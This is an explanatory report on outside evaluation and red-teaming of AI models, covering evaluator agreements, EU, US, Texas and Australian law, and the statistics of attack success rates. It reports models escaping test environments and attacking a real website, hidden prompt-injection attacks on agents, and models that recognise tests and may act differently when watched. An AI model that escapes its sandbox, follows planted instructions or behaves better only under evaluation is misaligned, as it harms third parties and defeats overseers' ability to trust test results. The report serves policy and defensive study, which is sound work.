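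| Agreement | What the company can keep out of the report | What the evaluator can say about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Anthropic | Information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture; no veto | Whether METR thinks the redactions are justified |
| Apollo Research and OpenAI | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | How the redactions affect Apollo's conclusions |
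| Transluce and OpenAI | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | Which access requests OpenAI declined, and whether restrictions affected the conclusions |

OpenAI's protocols include "responsible disclosure periods", in which an evaluator typically delays publishing a finding while the developer fixes the problem.

Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace, but OpenAI can vet the Transluce staff who take part. There is also a ban on publishing results about internal-only models, which is a bigger concern because such a model was involved in the Hugging Face break-in. The full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board but not to the public.

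Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's explanation that it can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week, Apollo needs the logs or OpenAI's confirmation before publishing that. Apollo can still report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

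Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce says its own access isn't comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of evaluators, but concludes that the programme does not meet chief executive Sam Altman's September promise, which seems a fair reading of the terms.

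### What redaction did to one report

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much a company can remove from an assessment even without a veto. METR examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, not just the narrow categories it described in October. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the material could help other developers.

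METR published its main conclusions anyway, with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that there are gaps, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of the redacted evidence. That is harder to do because, as METR notes, much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

A committee of the British Parliament asked for the full text. On 4 December, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, Pip White (2026), refused but acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day that commercial secrecy is a reason not to publish the report, but doesn't justify withholding it from a committee that would keep it confidential. Byrne asked for a copy by 11 December.

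The EU's arrangement is closer to what Byrne wants, because the AI Office receives Model Reports in confidence and can compare a company's conclusions with its evidence.

### Secrecy and security

Companies have real reasons for some of these limits. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators publish because they feared exposing trade secrets. A description of an effective training method could be very valuable to a competitor and could help a less careful developer catch up.

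Hackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and probed its systems in May. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive but considers both incidents near misses. An evaluator that held the weights of an unreleased model would attract more capable attackers.

Testing can cause damage. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes four cases in which Anthropic's models reached the open internet during evaluations. One model attacked a real company's website in four runs. The same outside partner had built all the evaluations, and the models were running without the usual cyber safeguards. Outside testing therefore needs a well-sealed test environment as much as it needs access.

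These risks justify secure rooms, background checks and a delay while the company fixes a flaw, but not letting the company suppress an unfavourable conclusion that reveals no secret. Apollo's terms with OpenAI make roughly this distinction.

### Legal protection for outside testers

Everyone discussed so far had the developer's permission. Suppose a student discovers that the bank's chatbot will reveal another customer's account number if someone phrases the request as a poem. To confirm it, the student has to try several times, and each attempt looks like an attack. The bank might close the student's account or threaten to sue. A cautious student would keep quiet, and the flaw would remain for someone else to find, possibly a thief.

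The case for legal protection is that it removes this risk for people who test in good faith and allows research that no company has chosen, paid for or edited. But good faith is hard to tell from bad, because a fraudster who gets caught can claim to be a researcher. A workable rule therefore needs conditions that the bank can check afterwards, such as how much customer data the person copied and how soon they reported the flaw.

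Under Measure 3.5 of the Code, unless a model counts as similarly safe or safer, signatories give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to it after its release, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against these evaluators for testing the model or publishing findings. In return, the evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the signatory's disclosure policy, which can't delay publication for more than 30 business days except in exceptional cases, such as when publishing would materially increase the risk.

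This is a promise by the company, so it doesn't bind a public prosecutor. It also seems to cover only evaluators the company has accepted under its published criteria. It wouldn't help the student or anyone testing a product whose maker hasn't signed the Code.

The EU AI Act itself has no general protection for outside testers. Its recital on legitimate red-teaming for child sexual abuse material depends on a defence in national law. EU whistleblower rules can protect employees and others who learn of a breach through their work. The chairs of the Code's safety chapter consider that protection incomplete and want the AI Office to open its own channel for anonymous reports.

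Australia's guidance and NIST AI 600-1 are voluntary, so neither can protect a tester from a lawsuit or a criminal charge. The bank could still publish a policy in which it invites people to report flaws and promises not to sue those who follow its rules. Without such a policy, the student's safest course is to ask the bank for permission before sending the second poem.

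## Legal force: what follows if a company does not test

The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover for putting one of the most capable models on the EU market without adversarial testing. Ignoring NIST AI 600-1 or Australia's guidance breaks no law. But if an untested product causes harm, the company may still be liable under other laws, such as those on privacy or misleading claims.

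### From a request for documents to a recall

The AI Office's first formal power, under Article 91, is to require a developer to hand over technical documentation, Model Reports and other evidence of compliance (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). This may be enough to establish a breach when a test is missing, because Article 55 requires developers to document their adversarial testing. A developer with no record of that testing has breached the duty even if it did test the model.

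If the documents don't settle the matter, the Office can test the model itself. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, it can do so either when it lacks the information to judge whether the developer complies or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. It first consults the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can then appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. Before the Commission requests access, the Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards.

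Article 92 doesn't mention helpful-only versions, which the Office would need in order to see what a model can do without its safeguards. The Commission can ask for access by "further appropriate technical means and tools", which is probably broad enough to cover them. But a developer that never made a helpful-only version could reply that it has nothing to hand over.

The third power is to request measures. According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission can ask a developer to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which deal with documentation, copyright and representatives in the EU. The list does not include Article 55, which contains the adversarial testing duty. Read literally, Article 93 gives the Commission no express power to order a developer to run a test it skipped. Christoph describes the power more broadly than the article does, as covering a developer's obligations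 in general.

The Commission has other ways to get a developer to test. It can require the developer to reduce a systemic risk, but only if the Commission's own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about one. It can restrict sales of the model, withdraw it or recall it if this is "necessary and appropriate". A developer can also offer commitments during a structured dialogue, and the Commission can make these binding and close the case. These commitments are meant to cover mitigation, but a developer that wants to keep its model on the market would presumably agree to better tests too.

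### How large a fine can get

The European Commission's *Article 101* page confirms that the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million, so a developer with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to 15% of it. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. Christoph puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion.

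The Commission can fine a developer only for intentionally or negligently doing at least one of four things: breaching the Act's relevant provisions, failing to answer a request for information properly, ignoring a measure requested under Article 93, or refusing access for an evaluation. The maximum fine is the same for all four, so a developer cannot lower it by hiding an unfavourable test report. Because ignoring a requested measure can lead to a fine, the "requests" in Article 93 are effectively mandatory.

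A fine will not come quickly, because the Commission must first send the developer its preliminary findings and hear its reply. It must also weigh the gravity and duration of the breach. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

Whether the maximum fine deters developers depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose the developer with a turnover of €10 billion would lose €50 million in sales by delaying its model for four weeks of testing. If a €300 million fine were the only risk, skipping the tests would be more profitable unless the developer thought the chance of that fine was above one in six. Losing the whole EU market for a few months would cost much more, so the threat of withdrawal may be a stronger incentive to test than the threat of a fine.

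The Commission has had these powers since 2 August 2026, but older models have longer to comply. Under Article 111(3) (explained on rgpd.com's *Article 111* page), the deadline is 2 August 2027 for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, the open-weight model from the earlier compute example, in July 2024, so it has until the 2027 deadline. A model released in September 2025 got no extension.

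Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* gives the same maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of turnover for breaches by providers and deployers of high-risk systems such as the hiring tool. The duties for these systems start in December 2027 at the earliest.

### Four months of questions

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler's firm represents AI developers in the EU, so this is close to a first-hand account. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) counts more than 30 recipients but dates the requests to 1 September. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de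 sécurité* says the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

The Commission sharpened its tone in September, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not publicly linked a recall to specific incidents before.

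In October, the Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-in at Hugging Face and about an Anthropic model that had got into three outside organisations during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already volunteered documents, but the Office found them insufficient. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the Office's requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. Article 55 doesn't require external evaluation, although the Code normally does.

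Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission asked more questions in November. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed in their risk assessments. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the Commission's response that it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers. As of 6 December, the Commission had therefore used only the first of its powers, requesting information, in these two cases, and no court had yet had a decision to review.

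The main legal obstacle is the Act's exemption for research. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but lawyers doubted this in October because both incidents happened during testing. The same dispute came up earlier over models that a company uses only in-house. If the lawyers are right, a developer could skip adversarial tests during training without any consequence under Article 55, even though some of the worst incidents so far happened at that stage. The Commission's reading would let it act on what happened inside a laboratory before the model went on sale.

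The Office also has to notice that a test is missing. Christoph describes the unit responsible for the most capable models as small, and cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain to expand it to at least 160 staff by 2030. The signatories of an open letter summarised by Uuk, including the AI researcher Stuart Russell, object that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check these claims, including evaluation results, and the Commission to use the rest of its powers to follow up its requests.

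The Office now has a tool for whistleblowers. A company that builds its product on someone else's model can also report a suspected breach of Articles 53 to 55 through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). The hiring firm could use this channel if it suspected that its supplier had never red-teamed the licensed model, but it would probably hesitate because it depends on that supplier.

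The Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law for large online platforms, gives some idea of how quickly it may enforce the AI Act. Christoph recalls that the Commission opened its first formal proceedings under the Digital Services Act, against X, within months, but imposed no fines in the first year. The team enforcing that act was larger and more experienced than the AI Office's.

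### What signing the Code proves

A company that signs the Code of Practice promises to follow it, but its signature does not show whether it has tested a model. The European Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, though a signatory has to follow the Code to do so. If it releases a model without the outside evaluators that Appendix 3.5 normally requires, it can no longer use the Code to demonstrate compliance.

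That would not automatically put the company in breach of the Act, since it could argue that its own tests satisfied Article 55. The Code isn't law, so any fine would have to be for breaching the Act or refusing to cooperate. But under Article 101, the Commission takes a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. The article doesn't specify whether they raise or lower the fine. Keeping the commitments would presumably lower it, and a company that broke them could find it hard to argue that it had merely been careless.

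According to Christoph, the Commission's guidelines promise signatories more trust, while companies that haven't signed the Code should expect more requests for information and have to answer them in more detail. The guidelines suggest that such a company could compare its own measures with the Code's, item by item. If it gave its testers ten business days instead of the 20 that the Code gives as an example, it would have to show why ten were enough, perhaps because the team reused simulated networks from an earlier test. The Code therefore influences companies that refused to sign it, since the Office has no other detailed basis for comparison.

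The full signatories include the large developers named in the first section and many smaller firms, such as Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs and Pleias. No Chinese developer is on the list.

xAI, which signed only the Safety and Security chapter, has to demonstrate compliance with the transparency and copyright rules some other way. It said in July 2025 that it supported AI safety but considered other parts of the Code harmful to innovation, and the copyright rules an overreach. For red teaming, xAI's partial signature is worth as much as a full one.

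Meta refused to sign at all. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued that month that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The second complaint has some basis on testing, because the Code's rules on outside evaluators, testers' qualifications and access after release are more specific than anything in Article 55. But Meta would face at least as much legal uncertainty if it had to work out on its own with the AI Office what a duty to test to the "state of the art" means in practice.

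### The American profile after the revoked order

NIST AI 600-1 is not legally binding by itself, and it remained in place after President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025.

The revocation did end one binding rule on red teaming. Under the order, companies developing models trained with more than 10^26 operations had to report their red-team results to the federal government, though they could decide how to test. Still, the rule was the closest the United States had come to Article 55 of the EU AI Act, although the US compute threshold was ten times as high.

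A voluntary document can gain legal force when a legislature, a regulator or a customer refers to it, as the Texas legislature has done with NIST's profile.

### The Texas defence

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, it covers anyone who does business in Texas, makes a product that Texans use, or develops or deploys an AI system there. It would therefore cover an Australian firm with customers in Houston.

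The act doesn't require anyone to test, so a company doesn't violate it merely by failing to red-team its product. The Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code*, which contains the act's text, instead prohibits certain uses of AI. For example, a company may not develop or deploy a system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, or in a way that intentionally encourages people to harm themselves or commit crimes.

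Under section 552.105(e)(2), a court may not find a company liable if the company "discovers a violation of this chapter" in one of four ways, which include red teaming.

| How the company discovers the violation | Must it follow NIST's profile or a similar framework? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| (A) Feedback from a developer, deployer or other person | No | A rejected applicant complains |
| (B) Testing, including adversarial or red-team testing | No | Testers change the nationality on 500 applications and compare the rankings |
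| (C) Following guidelines from state agencies | No | A check in the guidelines exposes the problem |
| (D) An internal review process | Yes, substantially | A company lawyer reads the ranking rules |

The law firm Jackson Walker interprets item (D) differently in *Texas 89th Legislature*, treating substantial compliance with the NIST profile as a separate defence, whether or not the company has discovered anything. That would make the profile very valuable, since a company could adopt it once and be protected.

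Under the statute's wording, following the profile is a condition for using item (D), not a separate defence. All four items complete the phrase "discovers a violation of this chapter through", and item (D) ends with "an internal review process". Those last words would have no function if following the profile were a defence by itself. Compliance with the profile could still help a company in another way, because the act presumes that the company used reasonable care unless the attorney general shows otherwise.

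Suppose a manager at the hiring firm secretly sets its tool to mark down applicants from one country. The firm's red team discovers the pattern by swapping applicants' nationalities, and reports it. The firm then has a defence under (B), even if nobody there has read NIST AI 600-1. A competitor that follows the profile fully but never discovers the same problem has no defence under this clause.

This rewards companies for looking for violations, though less than it first appears to. Item (A) also protects a company that never tests but learns of the violation from an angry applicant. The clause also doesn't explicitly require the company to fix what it finds. A court would probably be reluctant to excuse a firm that discovered discrimination and carried on, but it would have to find grounds for holding the firm liable elsewhere in the act.

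Another part of the defence, 552.105(e)(1), under which a company isn't liable if another person uses its system in a prohibited way, removes much of the reason to test for misuse. A developer whose chatbot helps a stalker can therefore rely on this clause whether or not it tried to prevent such misuse. The act also treats the bank from the earlier sections as complying with the ban on discrimination if the bank is federally insured and complies with banking law.

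The penalties are modest by EU standards. Only the attorney general can sue under the act, and must first give a company 60 days to cure the violation. After that, the penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for a curable violation and $80,000 to $200,000 for an uncurable one. A continuing violation adds $2,000 to $40,000 a day, or $180,000 to $3.6 million over 90 days. A company faces no penalty for a system it hasn't deployed.

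The attorney general can also demand records after a complaint, including the metrics a company uses to evaluate its system and the system's known limitations. A company that has not tested its system would have little to send. No court is known to have ruled on the clause yet, so the disagreement over item (D) remains open.

### False claims, federal contracts and early access

Under American law, a company that skips a test takes a greater legal risk if it advertises the result it never tested for than if it says nothing. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without a special AI law. In 2024, it accused DoNotPay of selling a "robot lawyer" without testing whether its answers were as good as a human lawyer's. DoNotPay settled for $193,000. That same year, the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, a healthcare company,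 over its claims about how rarely its product produced fabricated information. Pieces denied wrongdoing.

The FTC's 2023 case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid went further, because the missing test was part of the alleged offence. According to the FTC, Rite Aid had used facial recognition to look for shoplifters without first checking its accuracy, and staff then confronted innocent customers. Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using the technology for surveillance. All three companies settled, so no judge had to decide how much testing the law requires. The cases concerned accuracy, and none was based on a failure to simulate an attacker.

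Federal purchasing can make testing compulsory for companies that want US government customers. A White House memorandum of April 2025, M-25-21, requires federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before they use it. An agency can pass this requirement on to its suppliers, and a contract that cites NIST AI 600-1 would make the cited actions mandatory. A supplier that then invented its red-team results could lose the contract and, under the False Claims Act, have to pay the government three times its losses.

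In June 2026, a US executive order called for a "voluntary framework" to give the federal government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But the same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, describes the result as licensing in practice.

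The arrangement lets government testers attack a model but doesn't require the developer to run its own attacks. It also has no equivalent of the EU's published steps, which set out what the Commission must do before it imposes a fine. A developer in the United States therefore has to guess what will happen if it declines a voluntary request, and most developers will probably cooperate because of that uncertainty.

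A pending bill in Congress may replace some of this. Mills reports that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced it in September 2026 to create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day.

### Existing law in Australia

The Voluntary AI Safety Standard "does not seek to create new legal obligations", according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The legal landscape for AI in Australia*. The same page lists existing laws that apply to AI, none of which requires red teaming by name. They become relevant when something goes wrong and a regulator, customer or injured worker asks what the company did to prevent it. Until the planned regulator for frontier developers exists, these laws are the main legal reason for any company in Australia to test.

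The table applies four of them to the bank's chatbot and the warehouse accident detector. The last column lists the nearest precedents, none of which was about red teaming.

| What went wrong | Law | What someone would have to show | Tried in court? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot leaks account data | Privacy | The bank didn't take reasonable steps to protect personal information | Yes, without AI: Australian Clinical Labs had to pay A$5.8 million in 2025 after a data breach |
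| The chatbot quotes a wrong interest rate | Misleading conduct | The answer was likely to mislead customers | Yes, for a ranking algorithm: Trivago had to pay A$44.7 million in 2022 |
| The detector misses a worker behind a pallet | Negligence or product liability | The company failed to take reasonable care, or the product had a safety defect | No known Australian case about an AI system |
| The board never asks whether anyone tested the chatbot | Directors' duties | A director didn't act with due care and diligence | No known case about AI testing |

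Misleading conduct is the easiest of these to prove, because the bank's good intentions are no defence. If the chatbot tells a customer that a loan costs 5% and the bank charges 7%, the tests the chatbot passed hardly matter, because testing helps the bank here only by preventing wrong answers. The rules for financial services are in a separate statute from the general Australian Consumer Law but are very similar.

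Privacy law requires a bank to take reasonable steps, and its test records are evidence of whether it did. A bank that red-teamed its chatbot, found a leak and fixed it can show those records even if a thief later finds another leak. If the bank did no tests, it has to argue that it could not reasonably have been expected to test. That argument is harder for financial companies to make after *ASIC v RI Advice* (2022), in which the Federal Court found that a financial advice business had breached its licence duties by failing to manage its cybersecurity risks adequately.

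Product liability law comes closest to directly addressing a failure to test. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists defects in the "testing of the system" among the safety defects for which a manufacturer may be liable. The maker of the warehouse detector could therefore face a claim if it tested only on footage of workers in plain view. Product liability covers injury and property damage, so it would not help a customer who lost money because of a chatbot.

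In a negligence case, the injured worker also has to prove that the failure caused the harm. Suppose the detector's maker ran no tests with hidden workers. The injured worker's lawyer would have to show that a reasonable company would have run them, that the tests would have exposed the fault, and that the maker would then have fixed it. Showing that the tests would have exposed the fault should be easy if the detector misses every hidden worker. It would be much harder if only one tester in 200 would trigger the fault, because the company could say that a competent red team might have missed it too.

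A voluntary standard doesn't bind the court, but it can influence what counts as reasonable. A customer's lawyer could argue that the government had advised companies since 2024 to include red teaming in their test plans for chatbots, and that the bank ignored this advice. The 2025 guidance gave deployers like the bank a better answer to this argument, because it mentions red teaming only for developers.

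In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia, Canada, ordered the airline to pay a passenger about C$800 after its chatbot gave wrong information about refunds for bereavement fares. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The decision doesn't bind Australian courts. The sum would be minor for a bank, but the total might be significant if a thousand customers received the same wrong answer.

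## What a red-team result can and cannot show

A successful attack in a red-team report gives a regulator, court or customer strong evidence of a fault, because the testers can save the attack and show that it works. A report without successful attacks is harder to interpret, because the product may be well protected or the testers may have lacked time, skill or luck.

### What 300 clean tests prove

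The role of luck is easy to calculate. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of triggering a fault, a red team has a 37% chance of missing the fault in 100 attempts and a 5% chance of missing it in 300.

The calculation also works in reverse. Suppose the bank tests its chatbot on 300 randomly chosen customer questions and finds no bad answers. If the true failure rate were 1%, the bank would have had a 95% chance of seeing at least one. It can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. A good approximation for other large samples is:

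upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ number of tests without a failure

The bank needs 3,000 tests with no failures to bring the bound down to 0.1%. That much testing may be worthwhile, because a 1% failure rate across 50,000 conversations a month would mean 500 bad answers.

The bound applies only to questions like those in the sample, and an attacker doesn't choose questions at random. Suppose one phrasing in 100,000 makes the chatbot reveal another customer's account number. A random sample of 300 has only a 0.3% chance of including such a phrasing. But a thief can study each refusal, change the wording and try again. A phrasing that works once may work nearly every time, and other people can copy it. The bank's 1% figure would still be correct for ordinary customers, but it wouldn't measure the risk from the thief.

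A red team's attempts aren't a random sample. If five testers make 60 attempts each and all pose as fraud investigators, their 300 attempts mostly test one idea.

### From 11% to 81% on the same model

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measured how much difference new attacks make. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first released in January 2025, describes tests of an AI agent in simulated workplaces. The agent does an ordinary task for a user, such as dealing with email, and comes across instructions that an attacker has hidden in the material. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out those instructions.

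The agent ran on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then among the models most resistant to such attacks. The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases. CAISI's staff and red-teamers from the UK AI Security Institute then devised new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random subset of the tasks and tested them on the rest, so the attacks couldn't succeed merely by fitting the practice tasks. The best new attack succeeded in 81% of cases. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings they weren't designed for.

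Both tests used the same model, so the whole increase came from the testers' work. A company that had run only the existing attacks could have reported 11% in good faith.

Repeated attempts also raised the average success rate on five selected tasks, from 57% for one attempt to 80% over 25. The formula predicts almost 100%. Tests of Claude Opus 4.5 by the security company Gray Swan show a similar gap. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. Starting from 4.7%, the formula gives 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100.

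The likely reason is that the averages mix easy and hard targets. If attacks succeed 10% of the time in half the scenarios and never in the other half, the average success rate is 5% for one attempt. After 100 attempts, attacks have succeeded in nearly all of the first half and none of the second, so the rate levels off at 50%. The bank can therefore learn little from a single average about which half its product belongs to.

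An average success rate can also hide differences in severity. CAISI's five tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to copying and deleting a user's files and demanding a ransom. CAISI recommends looking at each task separately, because a low success rate for the ransom attack could matter more than a high one for the harmless email.

### Thousands of attackers

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to attack 22 models in March and April 2025. Few companies could employ that many attackers. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly on every type of forbidden behaviour in the contest. Attacks hidden in outside material succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed into the chat. If a bank's chatbot also reads documents, red-teaming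 only the chat window would therefore miss the more dangerous route.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition that used only hidden instructions. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent's reply also gave the user no sign of it. The 464 participants succeeded against all 13 models, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

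These rates depend on which attempts the organisers count. Participants made 271,588 attempts, sent 67,634 of them to the judges and succeeded 8,648 times. A company could honestly report a success rate of 3.2% of all attempts or 12.8% of the attempts participants thought worth submitting.

The number of successes also kept rising roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, and the participants showed no sign of running out of ideas, so they would probably have found more in another week. A company's red team that finds ten faults in ten days would probably also find more if it kept testing.

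Participants had some advantages over real attackers, since they could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the results as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single message. That is reasonable given what participants knew, but more skilled attackers could succeed more often. A few strong participants already had a disproportionate influence on the results.

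CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks that worked on more robust models often worked on less robust ones too, but not the other way round. A developer therefore can't learn much about a robust new model by testing it with attacks collected on less robust ones.

### A stronger attacker in September 2026

Newer models resist old attacks much better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, includes a test with 1,804 attacks from Gray Swan's competitions. An attacker had a 1.0% chance of success against Fable 5.1 within 15 attempts. The lowest rate for another developer's model was 9.2%, and most were between 24% and 53%.

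Gray Swan also tested Anthropic's models with an automated attacker that learns from its attempts. It gave the attacker 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios, then repeated the test with a stronger version trained longer and on more varied attacks. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded. The extra safeguards scan incoming material for hidden instructions before the model acts on it.

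| Model | Older attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, extra safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% | 18.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% | 12.8% |

Opus 5 looked more than three times as robust as Fable 5.1 against the older attacker, but did much worse against the stronger one. A test with a weak attacker can therefore rank models in the wrong order, which matters to a bank choosing between them.

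Anthropic calls the stronger test "highly permissive" because the attacker had practised on the same 40 scenarios. Real attackers usually don't know the target so well, and repeated attempts may get them caught. The 90.9% result is therefore a poor forecast of what will happen to customers. The 2.7% result is no better, because it came from an attacker with the same advantage and less training. To its credit, Anthropic published both results and plans to use the stronger attacker as its main coding test.

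The figures for Fable 5.1 also show why a report has to specify what the testers attacked. In the stronger test, Anthropic's filters redirected about 64% of the requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. All the successful attacks were on Opus 4.8, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Customers use the filters and both models together, so the 56.9% figure is the right one for them, but it would mislead a researcher who wanted to know how robust Fable 5.1 is on its own.

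Other tests also found that adaptive attacks work best. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) covers automated attacks on Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, using 7,826 harmful requests. Attacks that adjust to the model's answers accounted for most of the successes, while fixed ways of disguising a request almost always failed. Dziemian and colleagues cite *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) for adaptive attacks that easily got past defences whose reported attack success rate was 0%.

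Red-team results also depend on the setting and the route of attack. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, according to VentureBeat. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, the attack success rate was 17.8% for a single attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. Extra safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives a failure rate of about 0.05% for direct attacks and 3.77% for hidden ones. Either company could have published only its lower figure.

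Testing one model can also miss misuse that combines several. Trajectory Labs, an outside company, spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to produce working cyberattacks and never succeeded with that model alone. In four sessions, the testers obtained a working attack by combining harmless-looking material from Fable 5.1 with the work of a less capable model. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have produced similar results on their own. If so, Fable 5.1 added little, but a test that counts only complete attacks from a single model can't show whether that is true.

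### Models that recognise a test

The most advanced models can often tell when they are being tested, as Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) point out in *EvalDetectBench*. They may therefore behave differently with testers than with customers, but the tests so far rely on a model behaving the same way with both. If models behave better in tests, a clean report makes them look safer than they are.

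Ordinary tests seem to be fairly easy for models to spot. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 showed substantially more signs of recognising a test in traditional evaluations than in real traffic. In tests that simulated everyday use, the rate of such signs was much closer to that in real traffic. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions that it may be in a test significantly more often than earlier models did.

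It is less clear how much suspecting a test changes what models do. In *SayDo* (2026), which tests models on dangerous tasks for robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. The suspicion may have made it more careful, but the most obviously dangerous tasks may also look most like tests, and the model might have refused those anyway. *SayDo* found no systematic effect on outcomes. In one episode, the model's reasoning described the situation as a simulated test in which refusing might be correct, but the model then carried out the dangerous instruction.

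Experiments that directly change a model's awareness of testing are better evidence. Anthropic ran one on Claude Opus 4.6, and Mowshowitz quotes the result in *Claude Opus 4.6* on the blog thezvi. When researchers suppressed the internal signals linked to recognising a test, the model cooperated somewhat more with misuse and harmful instructions, while other results hardly changed. Anthropic notes that suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would do the same with real customers.

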